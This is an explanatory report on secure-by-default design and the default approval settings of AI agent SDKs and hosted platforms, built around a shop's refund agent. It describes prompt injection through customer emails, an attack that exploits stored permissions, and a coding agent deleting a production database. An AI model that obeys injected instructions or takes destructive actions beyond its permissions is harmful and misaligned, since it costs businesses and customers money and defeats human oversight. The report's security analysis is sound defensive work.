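# Secure-by-default software and the default settings of AI agent SDKs

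## What is a default in an agent SDK, and who can change it?

A default is the setting that software uses when nobody has chosen another one. Companies that develop AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, now also publish agent SDKs, which are software that other people use to build agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, as well as answer questions. The SDK has default settings for what an agent may do without a person's approval, and a developer who never looks at those settings gets the ones the company chose.

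By the 1960s, computer scientists were discussing default settings for who could read which files on a shared machine. Much of their reasoning applies to agents, though a few things are new.

### A refund agent

A small online shop might build an agent to help with its support inbox and give it separate tools for reading incoming emails, looking up orders and issuing refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her money back.

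*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the paper's account of the loop, applied here to the shop, the program around the model is called the runtime. It puts together a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools, and the new email. The runtime sends the list to the model, which returns a tool call. This is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, here the order lookup and an order number. The runtime runs the lookup, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back. On the next pass the model returns a call to the refund tool for, say, $40. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a maximum number of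 steps.

So the model only requests the refund, and ordinary code then carries out the request or doesn't. The defaults that matter most control how the runtime handles that request. It can pay the refund at once, refuse it, or pause and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse this one action.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a documentation page for the company's agent toolkit, describes a support agent similar to the refund agent, with a tool that cancels orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the runtime records an interruption instead of cancelling the order and returns a saved state. The developer's application approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from the saved state, much later if necessary. The sample code prints a notice that approval is required and then approves the cancellation without asking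 anyone. The automatic approval is presumably a placeholder, but if a developer pastes the code in unchanged, it will approve every call without human review.

The shop could instead write "never refund more than $50 without checking" into the agent's standing instructions. Pirch and colleagues regard such text as suggestion, not enforcement, because only the model interprets it and later text can override it. Incoming emails are later text, so a fraudster can try to override the limit by emailing instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The refund agent can already see order records and reads mail from strangers, so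 it will have all three once the shop also lets it answer customers.

An agent SDK (software development kit) is a library that supplies the loop ready-made. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* compares the company's Agent SDK with three alternatives: Claude Code, a coding agent that developers use directly from a terminal, and two products for building agents, a client library and a hosted platform called Managed Agents. With the client library, the builder calls the model directly and writes the loop, and so must also write any approval step. With the Agent SDK, Anthropic's code runs the loop inside the builder's own process. With Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the agent and normally also the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands execute. The builder supplies a configuration, which according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* includes the model, instructions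 and tools. A builder can wrap or replace a library that runs on their own machine, but on a hosted platform they can change only what the vendor exposes.

### From vendor to third party

Four parties matter in the refund example, and their powers shrink quickly down the chain.

| Party | In the refund example | What they can set |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The company that ships the SDK or platform | Which settings exist, their starting values, and any limit that nobody further down can lift |
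| Builder | The shop, or a contractor it hires | Which tools the agent has, which calls need approval, the standing instructions, how much the refund tool can pay out |
| User | The support clerk whose inbox the agent works through | Whatever the builder leaves open: usually the answer to each approval prompt, often an "always allow" button |
| Third party | The customer with the broken kettle, and every other customer whose order the agent can look up | Nothing |

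The customers are third parties because the agent works for the clerk. If the shop put the same agent in a chat window on its website, customers would become users, but they would have little more control over it. A malicious outsider can't change any settings either, but can still send messages to the inbox.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a longer chain that treats tool suppliers, and the merchants and websites that agents deal with, as separate actors. It recommends that security guidance address each actor according to the layers that actor controls. This is sensible for actors that control a layer, but it leaves customers dependent on choices made further up the chain.

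There is often another party between the builder and the user, such as an organisation's IT department. Claude Code, for instance, has managed, user, project and local settings. Anthropic intends the managed settings for security policies that an IT department enforces across an organisation and that individuals cannot override. The example in Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* forbids a list of actions and prevents users from bypassing permissions.

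The parties also differ in how reliable their settings are. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. They found that end users mostly write rules in ordinary language and rely on the model to follow them. Developers write configuration that is enforced by separate code, and the strongest layers, such as isolation by the operating system, require a programmer's or administrator's rights. For example, the model may not follow a clerk's note to "always check with me before refunding", but if a developer sets an approval flag, code blocks the refund until someone approves it.

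Users' changes also tend only to expand an agent's permissions. Each click on "always allow" adds to them, and in most of the systems Wang and colleagues examined, nothing in normal use reduces them. The researchers call this scope creep. An administrator can usually restore the earlier settings, but people rarely do, and few systems show how much the permissions have grown.

### Defaults, fixed limits and advice

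Suppose the SDK pauses before every refund unless the shop switches the pause off. The pause is a default. If the shop's payment provider also rejects any refund larger than the original payment, that limit is fixed for the shop because nothing in the SDK can change it.

A recommendation in the documentation is weaker than either, since it protects only the customers of builders who read and follow it. *Tool Approvals*, a page in the documentation for another toolkit, AI SDK, describes approval as useful for tools that spend money, yet AI SDK runs such tools automatically until the builder adds an approval rule. OpenAI likewise warns that applications built on its SDK do not inherit the automatic review in Codex, its coding agent, by default, and tells builders to add review themselves. A builder who has used Codex could easily assume that the SDK includes this review.

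Whether a rule can be changed depends on who is trying to change it. If the shop's administrator uses a managed setting to forbid refunds above $100, the administrator can later lift the ban, but the clerk cannot.

### Fail-safe defaults

The oldest argument for restrictive defaults concerns mistakes more than attackers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for controlling access on shared computers. Under one of these, fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless specified conditions are met, instead of allowing all access except what is specifically forbidden. They credit this principle to E. Glaser in 1965.

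Both approaches go wrong when somebody forgets something, which is bound to happen in a large system. Suppose the shop later gives its agent a fourth tool, which changes delivery addresses, and nobody updates the permissions. If the shop keeps a list of allowed tools, the new tool fails, the clerk complains and the developer fixes it that afternoon. If the shop keeps a list of forbidden tools, the new tool works for the kettle customer and for anyone impersonating her. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that an error in a system of explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, while an error in a system of exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

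They also wanted the system to check every access, and they were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An "always allow" button works this way, because it reuses an earlier approval. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies describe a hypothetical attack that uses stored permissions. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account details. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier and grants broad access at start-up, both ordinary configuration choices. An attacker takes over the component, the agent continues to rely on stored permissions, and the attacker gains access to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

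The other principle, psychological acceptability, can conflict with fail-safe defaults. Saltzer and Schroeder thought protection had to be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine. If a shop handles 300 refunds a day and each one triggers a prompt, the clerk will probably start clicking "allow" without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. The refund agent can therefore have fail-safe defaults and still lose most of their benefit. Saltzer and Schroeder did not claim that their principles always agree, and offered them as warnings, not absolute rules.

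### Secure by default and secure by design

The current official vocabulary comes from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other agencies, from seven countries in all, issued in April 2023. They call a product secure by default if it is "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without additional charge". Customers should not have to take further steps, and the product should make them acutely aware that moving away from the safe settings adds risk. The agencies compare this with seatbelts, which come with every new car.

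Secure by design means that the manufacturer identifies the likely threats before building the product and adds layers of defence so that one failure does not expose everything. A product can be secure by design but not by default, or the reverse. An SDK might have a carefully engineered approval mechanism that is off until the builder turns it on, which is good design with a poor default. Another might ship with every approval prompt switched on but have a flaw that lets a tool run without triggering any of them.

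Manufacturers often publish hardening guides, which explain how to make a product safe after installation, but many customers never learn that these exist. CISA and its partners also want to replace them with loosening guides, which start from a safe product and explain the risk of relaxing each setting. Ideally, the agencies write, "a setting should not exist", because the manufacturer has built in the most secure option. That would turn the default into a fixed limit, which is much easier to accept for a factory password than for a refund agent, since a shop that handles hundreds of $5 refunds has a decent reason to remove the pause.

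For an agent, being secure as shipped has to mean that it can do little damage when an attack gets through, because prompt injection is prevalent and the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone to stop it. The agent's permissions therefore matter most. Under the heading "Secure by default", ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and escalate to a human reviewer in uncertain situations. This offers less protection if escalation depends on the model's own assessment of uncertainty, because a well-written malicious email may not raise any doubt. Closer to Saltzer and Schroeder, they also recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools, granting the minimum permissions, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, the last recommendation means the shop should not give its agent the refund tool.

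### Four default stances

Wang and colleagues divide the range from restrictive to permissive into four stances, according to what a system does before any user has configured it.

An open default lets the refund agent read mail, look up orders and issue refunds from its first run, so the shop must work out what to forbid. With a partial default, the agent can still read mail and look up orders, but the runtime requires approval for each refund. With a closed default, no tool works until the shop grants it, so at first the agent may not even be able to open the inbox. A tiered default gives different layers different starting points. For example, the agent might have no route to the payment system until the shop opens one, but run every tool freely in a test environment with invented orders.

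The categories are useful, but Wang and colleagues' evidence for them is weaker. They attribute every public incident in their collection to open defaults, including the July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Yet elsewhere they trace that incident to an over-broad sandbox configuration, which may or may not have been the product's default. Two of their three examples of open defaults are modes that a person has to switch on, so they are not defaults by the paper's own definition. They also class Codex as closed, although they say it runs operations inside its sandbox without asking. They worked from public documentation, and one researcher coded most of the systems, with spot checks by a second.

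A partial default, which seems the natural choice for the refund agent, requires somebody to sort the harmless tools from the dangerous ones. A vendor can do that for tools it supplies, such as those for editing a file or running a command. But the shop wrote the refund tool, and the SDK receives it only as a function with a name and some parameters. The vendor can make the runtime ask before running every tool whose effect is unknown, make it ask about none of them, or leave the labelling to the builder. If the builder then labels nothing, the default is open in practice, even if the vendor calls it partial.

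A restrictive default slows the shop's work a little every day, and everyone there can see it, while a permissive one causes no visible trouble until something goes wrong, such as a refund going to the wrong person. Saltzer and Schroeder counted it as an advantage that people notice refusals quickly, but people also complain about them, and both the vendor and the builder can end the complaints by changing a setting. Do restrictive defaults last under that pressure? And when someone loosens them and money or data goes to the wrong place, who bears the loss: the vendor that shipped the setting, the shop that changed it, the clerk who clicked "allow", or the customer, who had no setting to change?

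## What do agent SDKs and hosted platforms ship with today?

As of early December 2026, default permissions vary by vendor. If the shop builds its refund agent on Anthropic's Agent SDK and sets no permissions, the SDK blocks the refund for the broken kettle. If it builds the same agent on OpenAI's Agents SDK, the refund goes through without anyone's approval. Several other frameworks work like OpenAI's, and a few smaller products allow everything by default, including shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system.

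### How the Claude Agent SDK decides

Anthropic's SDK runs Claude Code, so its behaviour depends on the Claude Code version. With version 2.1.302 or later, each run starts in a permission mode named "default" (labelled Manual in Claude Code's menus) unless the builder's code or a settings file sets another. The SDK then refuses every call that needs approval, unless the builder has supplied a way to approve it. Some calls never need approval, such as read-only shell commands, reading files inside the working directory, and handing work to a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts.

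Before that version, a run with no mode set could start in auto mode, where a classifier allows or blocks actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic, this could happen when the run didn't fetch feature flags (remote switches that turn features on and off), for instance because the builder had disabled telemetry or reached the model through another cloud provider. Two builders with identical permission code could therefore have had different defaults because one of them had disabled telemetry. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, so Anthropic currently gives builders a stricter default than it gives developers at a terminal.

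For each tool call, the SDK works through six steps in a fixed order:

1. Hooks, which are functions that the builder writes to run before a tool call. A hook can refuse the call. It can also return "allow", but the call still has to get past steps 2 and 3.
2. Deny rules. If one matches, the SDK refuses the call in every mode.
3. Ask rules. If one matches, the call goes straight to the builder's callback (step 6), even in the mode that otherwise approves everything.
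4. The permission mode. Bypass mode approves nearly every call that gets this far. Accept-edits mode approves file changes inside the working directory, including deletions. Default mode passes the call on.
5. Allow rules. If one matches, the SDK runs the tool.
6. The callback, a function that the builder writes to decide whatever is left, typically by asking a person. If there isn't one, the SDK refuses the call.

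This order is sensible because a call must pass the bans before any approval takes effect. Anthropic also keeps a short list of actions that no mode approves automatically, such as deleting the user's home directory. However, a builder can turn off the prompt for dangerous deletions in bypass mode.

### The refund agent in two SDKs

Suppose the shop has written its three tools, for reading email, looking up orders and issuing refunds, and has configured nothing else.

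In the Claude Agent SDK, the agent stops before it reaches the refund because the SDK refuses its first call, to the email tool. There are no hooks or rules, so default mode passes the call on to a callback, and the developer hasn't defined one. Anthropic's examples of calls that need no approval all involve built-in tools, so the shop's own tools presumably need it. The clerk has an agent that can't read the inbox, and the developer will probably hear about it the same day.

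The quickest fix is to put all three tools on the allow list. The agent then reads the email, finds the order and pays the $40 without asking anyone. The SDK also accepts a better fix, which is to list only the first two tools and write a callback that shows each refund to the clerk.

By default, the OpenAI Agents SDK runs all three tools without approval, and the customer gets her money. The developer can require approval for refunds by setting the `needsApproval` option on that tool, while the email and order tools still run automatically. OpenAI's *人机协作*, the Chinese edition of its guide to human approval, explains that the option also accepts a function instead of `true`. The shop could write one that requires approval only for refunds above $50. This might spare the clerk most of those 300 prompts a day, but a fraudster could still get several $49 refunds without review.

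A developer who forgets about permissions therefore ends up with a broken agent in one SDK and a working but exposed agent in OpenAI's. By Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning, the broken agent is better because somebody will notice it. But the developer may then fix it by listing all three tools, which recreates OpenAI's default.

### Approval one tool at a time

OpenAI's approach is common. A tool runs without approval unless the builder requires it, so a refund tool left at the default issues refunds without a person's review. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, builders require approval by wrapping a function in `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction`. The code that called the agent must then collect the person's answer and pass it back in a new run. Pydantic AI has a `requires_approval` option for the same purpose. AI SDK, as described earlier, also runs a builder's tool without approval until the builder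 adds a rule.

LangChain, another widely used framework, probably belongs with them. Wang and colleagues describe an interrupt function and a ready-made approval component that developers can add to let a person approve, edit or reject a call. An agent without either would presumably make its calls without waiting for approval. The controls they describe for Google's Agent Development Kit mostly limit what an agent can reach, through isolated execution, restricted access tokens and Google Cloud permissions. Those controls don't settle what the kit does with an unmarked refund tool.

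Marking tools individually lets the builder set precise approval rules, but those rules can miss the actions they are meant to catch. In the Python edition of its guide, OpenAI gives an example of a support agent whose email tool needs approval only if the subject line contains the word "refund". Because the model writes the subject line, an email promising a refund under a different subject would go out unreviewed. This is only sample code, but a rule based on the amount of money or the name of the tool would be much harder to get around.

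One approval can also cover many calls. In the OpenAI SDK, the application can extend an approval to all later calls to that tool in the same run. The SDK stores this decision in the saved state, so the approval still applies if the application shuts down and resumes the run a week later.

### Remote tools and hosted platforms

Many agents also use tools run by third parties, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server offer its tools to any agent that connects. These tools are riskier than functions the builder wrote, because the server's operator can add more tools later and a malicious server can copy sensitive data from the model's context. Anthropic and OpenAI both have restrictive defaults for MCP, though not in every product.

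Builders can call OpenAI's models directly through the Responses API. By default, OpenAI requests approval there before it shares any data with a remote MCP server, and each approval covers one call. However, the quickstart example switches approval off in every programming language. OpenAI explains that the example only searches public documentation, and advises builders to use approvals for sensitive data. But a later example also switches approval off, even though it reads the developer's Google Calendar. Builders who start from either example therefore get no approval requests unless they turn them back on.

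According to the guide *MCP connections*, OpenAI's hosted Agents API finds the MCP server's tools, calls them and returns the results, so the builder's application does not need to handle each call. The guide's section on tool access describes a list of allowed tools but no approval setting. A builder who moves an agent from the Responses API to the hosted service could therefore lose the pause for approval without deleting anything.

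On Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted platform, the default depends on where the tool comes from. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, built-in tools, including the shell, run automatically, while MCP tools wait for approval, with no time limit, so that a tool newly added to a server can't run unreviewed. Neither policy covers the shop's own refund tool. The platform sends refund requests to the shop's application, which decides whether to pay. If the shop's code executes every request it receives, refunds are paid without review by default.

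Letting shell commands run without approval is easier to justify on Managed Agents than on a developer's laptop, because the commands normally run in a sandbox that Anthropic operates. But the sandbox does little to protect customer data that the shop has copied into it.

### Products that allow everything

Some smaller vendors allow all agent actions by default. Agenta's hosted platform gives new agents the "Allow all" permission policy, according to its documentation page *Control what an agent can do*. Builders can switch to "Allow reads", which makes the agent ask before any action that lacks a read-only badge. Rivet's agentOS defaults to `allow_all` if the builder omits the setting, according to Rivet's *Approvals*.

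The clearest case for permissive defaults is in *capabilities.rs*, a source file from version 0.5.9 of a third-party library for the Rust programming language. The developers call the library "unopinionated" and leave security policy to its users. By default, an agent can read or change any file and run any command. One of the developers' automated tests confirms that the default permits `sudo rm -rf /`, a command to erase everything on the machine with administrator rights. The default is therefore deliberate, and the test would fail if anyone tightened it.

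The developers have a reason for this default. Crude bans on shell commands break legitimate work, and another test lists ordinary commands that the library must never block under full access, including some that an agent was refused in an earlier session. A builder who runs the agent in a disposable container may not need such bans, but a builder without one gets the same default.

The table gives the treatment of a call when the builder has set nothing.

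| Product | Builder's own tool | Shell command | Tool on a remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK, version 2.1.302 or later | SDK refuses | Read-only commands run; SDK refuses the rest | SDK refuses |
| Claude Managed Agents | Builder's application decides | Runs | Waits for approval |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Runs | Runs | Builder chooses for each server |
| Agenta | Runs | Runs | Runs |
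| Rust library, version 0.5.9 | Outside its permission settings | Runs | Outside its permission settings |

### Settings that combine in unexpected ways

A builder who understands each setting separately can still be wrong about what they do together. In the Claude Agent SDK, `allowed_tools` lists the tools that need no further approval. Every other tool stays available, even though the name sounds like a list of the only tools the agent may use.

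Suppose the shop's developer puts only the order lookup on the allow list and then, tired of refusals during testing, turns on bypass mode. The SDK applies the mode before the allow rules, so it approves a refund without checking the list. Anthropic warns about this, giving the example of an agent that has only file reading on its list but can still run shell commands and edit files. Subagents also inherit bypass mode, even though their instructions may be looser than the main agent's. The developer needs a deny rule to block a tool in this mode. For a locked-down agent, Anthropic suggests combining the allow list with `dontAsk` mode, which refuses any tool call that would otherwise prompt for approval.

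The allow list can also disable a check that the developer wrote. If the developer writes a callback that rejects refunds above $100 but also puts the refund tool on the allow list, the SDK approves each refund at step 5 and never runs the callback at step 6. The TypeScript version of the SDK prints one warning about this and continues, and the warning doesn't cover allow rules from a settings file. The check belongs in a hook because hooks run first.

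Some deny rules don't block what the builder intended. A deny rule that begins with `Write` and a file path matches nothing, because in the SDK, path rules for writing must begin with `Edit`. Deny rules in a project's settings file load by default, but not if the builder specifies which settings to load and leaves the project out. Even a correct ban on editing a folder doesn't stop a script that the agent runs from opening the files itself. An operating-system sandbox would stop it, but according to course slides from UT Austin, Claude Code's is off by default.

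The Rust library has a worse version of this problem. If a typo makes a banned-command pattern invalid, *capabilities.rs* treats the pattern as matching nothing, so the ban disappears without an error message. The same mistake in an allowed-command pattern blocks the command. An empty list of allowed commands allows all commands, though a cautious reader might expect it to allow none.

A builder using OpenAI's Responses API reported something similar in *Response API*, a post on the company's forum. The builder had supplied an empty list of tools exempt from approval, expecting every tool to need approval, but received no approval requests. This is one unconfirmed report, and OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour since.

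There are also gaps where two systems meet. AI SDK applies approval rules only to tools that it executes itself, not to those the model provider runs. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, automatic checks on incoming text run only for the first agent in a chain, and OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that could cause harm. In Rivet's agentOS, an application that subscribes to a session's events receives no approval requests unless the builder also sets the policy to "ask".

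Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent tool in which the user's chosen mode overrides "ask" rules written by the agent's author. Docker reasons that the author may be a stranger whose configuration the user downloaded, so the author shouldn't outrank the user. This protects the user well. But if a contractor builds a shop's agent with a rule to ask before refunds, and the clerk picks the autonomous mode, the customers lose that safeguard, though perhaps neither the contractor nor the clerk meant to remove it.

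Anthropic's hosted platform offers an optional policy, `auto`, under which the server evaluates each tool call partly by what the builder has asked for. The server treats everything in user messages as the builder's intent. If the shop ran its agent in a website chat, passed customers' words to it as user messages and issued refunds through a payment company's MCP server, a customer's demand for a refund would count in favour of issuing it. Anthropic tells builders to require approval for any tool they wouldn't let the people writing those messages run unreviewed.

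### Two surveys of agent permissions

Two broader surveys from 2026 each cover 21 systems, though not the same 21. Of the production systems that Wang and colleagues examined, 16 let someone limit what the agent can reach, 15 can ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies. None has people label data as trusted or untrusted, and none checks an agent's actions against the user's stated task.

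The figure of 14 looks too high as a count of systems. The paper's list of written-policy mechanisms in production has 14 rows, but three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor, a coding tool, which leaves 11 different systems. More importantly, these counts cover features that exist and don't show how many systems ask for approval by default. LangChain and Microsoft's framework both count as having approval, although the builder has to add it in both.

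In April 2026, Wang and colleagues concluded that the industry had settled on human judgement, and that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That account quickly became outdated. In interactive Claude Code sessions, a classifier now reviews actions by default and blocks those that go beyond the user's request. This is close to the task check that Wang and colleagues did not find in any system.

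The findings about approval prompts will probably stay accurate for longer. Most production prompts show the raw command on a single line, which a programmer may be able to judge but a support clerk usually can't. More detailed displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, appear mostly with file edits and code reviews.

For the second survey, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems, nearly all from academic papers, and directly tested five commercial agents in late May and early June: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up each one in a clean environment with a new account and, where the product allowed it, granted access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They then asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated this under every available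 setting, and finally tried to take the access away.

Four of the five asked the user for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex's automatic reviewer was off by default, but once a user turned it on, it applied to every tool in the session.

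The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed the request tagged as needing no approval, so the researchers hadn't simply missed a prompt. They reproduced the behavior at least three times across June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no setting that reliably made Claude ask every time.

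Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw access to a folder within the Claude Cowork app once the user had granted it. A new session started without the access, but an old one kept it and could use it again when reopened, despite a notice implying that the permission would end with the task.

These are finished products, so the results don't carry over directly to SDKs, where the builder writes the approval screen. The companies may also have changed the behaviour since the summer. Still, Michael and Roesner found the skipped approval only because they ran the agent and watched the log. Wang and colleagues worked from published material, from which they would have concluded that "Needs approval" works as its name suggests.

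## How strongly do defaults shape choices, and do developers keep them?

With their default settings, Anthropic's Agent SDK blocks an unapproved refund and OpenAI's issues it, but this difference matters only if builders keep those settings. Behavioural researchers have often measured how many people keep a preselected option, mostly among employees, shoppers and patients. There is less evidence on programmers and administrators. It suggests that builders will usually keep a permissive default, but will keep a restrictive one only if it rarely interferes with their work.

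### The average effect

The best-known field result on defaults comes from Madrian and Shea (2001), who compared two groups of new employees. One group joined a retirement savings plan automatically unless they objected, and the other had to sign up. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 86% of the first group ended up in the plan, against 50% of the second. Both groups could choose to join or not, and only the result of doing nothing differed.

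For *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues searched for every study up to May 2017 that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice. They found 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

The statistic d, or Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals ordinarily vary. If the amounts people saved followed a bell curve, a d of 0.68 would put the average person in the opt-out group ahead of about three-quarters of the opt-in group. For yes-or-no choices, the researchers converted the two percentages with an arcsine formula, usually written as

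d = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

where p₁ is the share of people who choose an option when it is the default and p₂ is the share who choose it when it isn't. Madrian and Shea's 86% and 50% give a d of about 0.80, a little above the average.

In the 38 yes-or-no results, the average gap was 27 percentage points. In *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a popular article about the project in Behavioral Scientist, the researchers describe this as people choosing the default "27 percent more often", which would be a smaller effect. If 40% of people choose an option when it isn't the default, a 27-point rise takes the figure to 67%, but a 27% rise takes it only to 51%.

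The effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significant in the expected direction, ten were not significant and two were significant in the opposite direction. Sampling chance explained only about 2% of the variation between results. One study in the collection asked parents about vaccinating their sons against HPV. White and colleagues report that 52% accepted when vaccination was the default and 75% when it wasn't. A vendor therefore can't assume that its own default will have a 27-point effect.

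### Why people stay with a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues considered three reasons people might keep a default. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever chose it, which the researchers call endorsement. Or they may treat it as something they already have and judge the alternatives against it, so that giving it up feels like a loss.

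To test these mechanisms, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each one. Studies with higher ratings for endorsement and for the reference point had larger effects. Ratings for effort had no detectable relationship with effect size, but this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the experiments deliberately varied it. The effort required to opt out varies a great deal among real policies. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

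Endorsement probably applies to an SDK. The vendor built the model and has seen how it fails, so a builder could reasonably take the default setting as expert advice. The vendor can also undercut that advice with its sample code. If the documentation recommends approvals but the sample beside it turns them off, as in OpenAI's quickstart, the builder gets conflicting advice and will probably paste the code.

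A developer who starts with approval prompts might feel that removing them gives up some protection. This effect may be weaker for the many developers who have already used another SDK or a coding agent with fewer approval prompts, because they may compare the new product with that one instead.

Permissive defaults are easier to keep than restrictive ones. An employee who stays in the savings plan doesn't have to think about it again, and neither does a builder who keeps the defaults in OpenAI's SDK, because the refund agent works. With the defaults in Anthropic's SDK, the agent can't open the inbox, so keeping them is much more trouble than adding a line to the allow list.

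The researchers' Behavioral Scientist article suggests that defaults have more influence when people don't care much about the choice, such as which search engine to use. The shop's developer may not care how the agent formats its logs, but will care whether it can read email.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, which can inflate a published average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with trim and fill, a method that uses lopsidedness in the published results to estimate which studies are missing. It estimated that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80, the opposite of what one would expect if null results had gone unpublished. A second test found no significant lopsidedness. The researchers advise caution about both checks because results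 this varied can make them unreliable.

In 2022 Maier and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of nudge experiments assembled by Mertens and colleagues. They argued that little evidence of an average effect remained after correcting for publication bias. Nudges include defaults, reminders and redesigned labels, and the collection mixed many such techniques, so their finding doesn't refute the retirement result. But it is a reason to treat 0.68 as a description of published experiments, not as an estimate for an untested setting.

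White and colleagues tested whether the effect of a default depends on how long people have to decide. In one experiment, 119 online workers imagined that they could give a 10-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. With two seconds to answer, 73% chose to donate when donating was the default and 31% when it wasn't. With unlimited time, the figures were 50% and 57%, a difference small enough to be chance. In a repeat with 222 people, the gap under time pressure was wider (86% against 32%), and the default kept some of its advantage without a time limit (74% against 57%).

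Deciding whether to donate 10 cents is very different from choosing a software setting. People with unlimited time took only about six seconds on average, and some of those given two seconds may have failed to click in time. Defaults also have a large effect on retirement saving, where employees have much longer to decide. So the result doesn't show that developers will ignore defaults if they have plenty of time to think about permissions.

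It may apply more to the support clerk. Someone handling 300 refunds a day might spend two seconds on each approval prompt. Whether pressing Enter allows or refuses the refund could then matter a great deal. This is a second default, inside the prompt, and the builder may never have considered it.

### Fading over time

Most experiments on defaults record one decision, but Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied the effects of automatic saving over several years. Between 2005 and 2011, nine US firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (a contribution rate that rises over time unless the employee objects) or both. The changes applied only to new staff, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

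Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, gave an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income. Including later years and other losses reduced the estimate to 0.6%.

Some of the reasons are specific to pensions. Employees often leave before they have a full right to their employer's contributions, and they cash out 42% of their balances when they go. Two other reasons could apply to software. First, people without the helpful default caught up by themselves. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* gives the example of employees hired before automatic enrolment, of whom about 25% were in the plan after one month, 55% after two and 80% by month 20. Builders with a permissive SDK might likewise add approvals later, perhaps after an agent issues a bad refund.

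The second reason is that many employees rejected the increases. Across 21 plans, 43% accepted the first automatic increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Earlier research put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. Apparently people find it easier to leave a future increase in place than to accept lower take-home pay now.

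Acceptance doesn't always fall like this. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, it was 63% after one year and still 60% after three. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their sample may have noticed each increase more than those in the Vanguard plans did. In the UK, the default pension contribution rose from 2% of income to 5% and then 8% without a significant increase in opting out, but employees who opted out also lost a growing contribution from their employer. In the refund shop, the builder instead has an incentive to remove the approval step, because each approval takes the clerk's time and keeping the step brings the builder no visible benefit.

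### Home routers and company sign-ins

Shah and Sandvig studied whether people changed the settings on their home Wi-Fi routers. Their article came up in a 2013 mailing-list discussion about the security company RSA's advice against using its own products. One participant guessed that most people had left the RSA product in its default mode, another pointed to the study, and ianG posted its abstract (*RSA recommends against use of its own products*, 2013).

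Wi-Fi routers broadcast enough information to identify the manufacturer and some of the settings. Shah and Sandvig listed the factory settings of particular brands and models, then looked for them in an online database of about 400,000 wireless routers and in their own survey of 1,996 routers in parts of Chicago. Only half of the users of the most popular brand had changed anything.

When manufacturers made a recommended setting the default, 96–99% of users had it, compared with 28–57% when experts urged users to make the change themselves. Shah and Sandvig wrote that the press and instruction manuals had told people to change their encryption settings, passwords and network names.

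The comparison was not randomized, so buyers of different router brands may have differed in other ways. Most owners were also not professionals, and encryption causes little trouble once each device has the password. Still, the gap is large enough that recommendations in SDK documentation look like a poor substitute for a safe default.

The best figures on professional administrators come from Microsoft. In 2017, despite promotional campaigns, only 0.7% of monthly users of its business identity service used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Microsoft made it free for all customers in 2018, and a year later usage was 1.8%.

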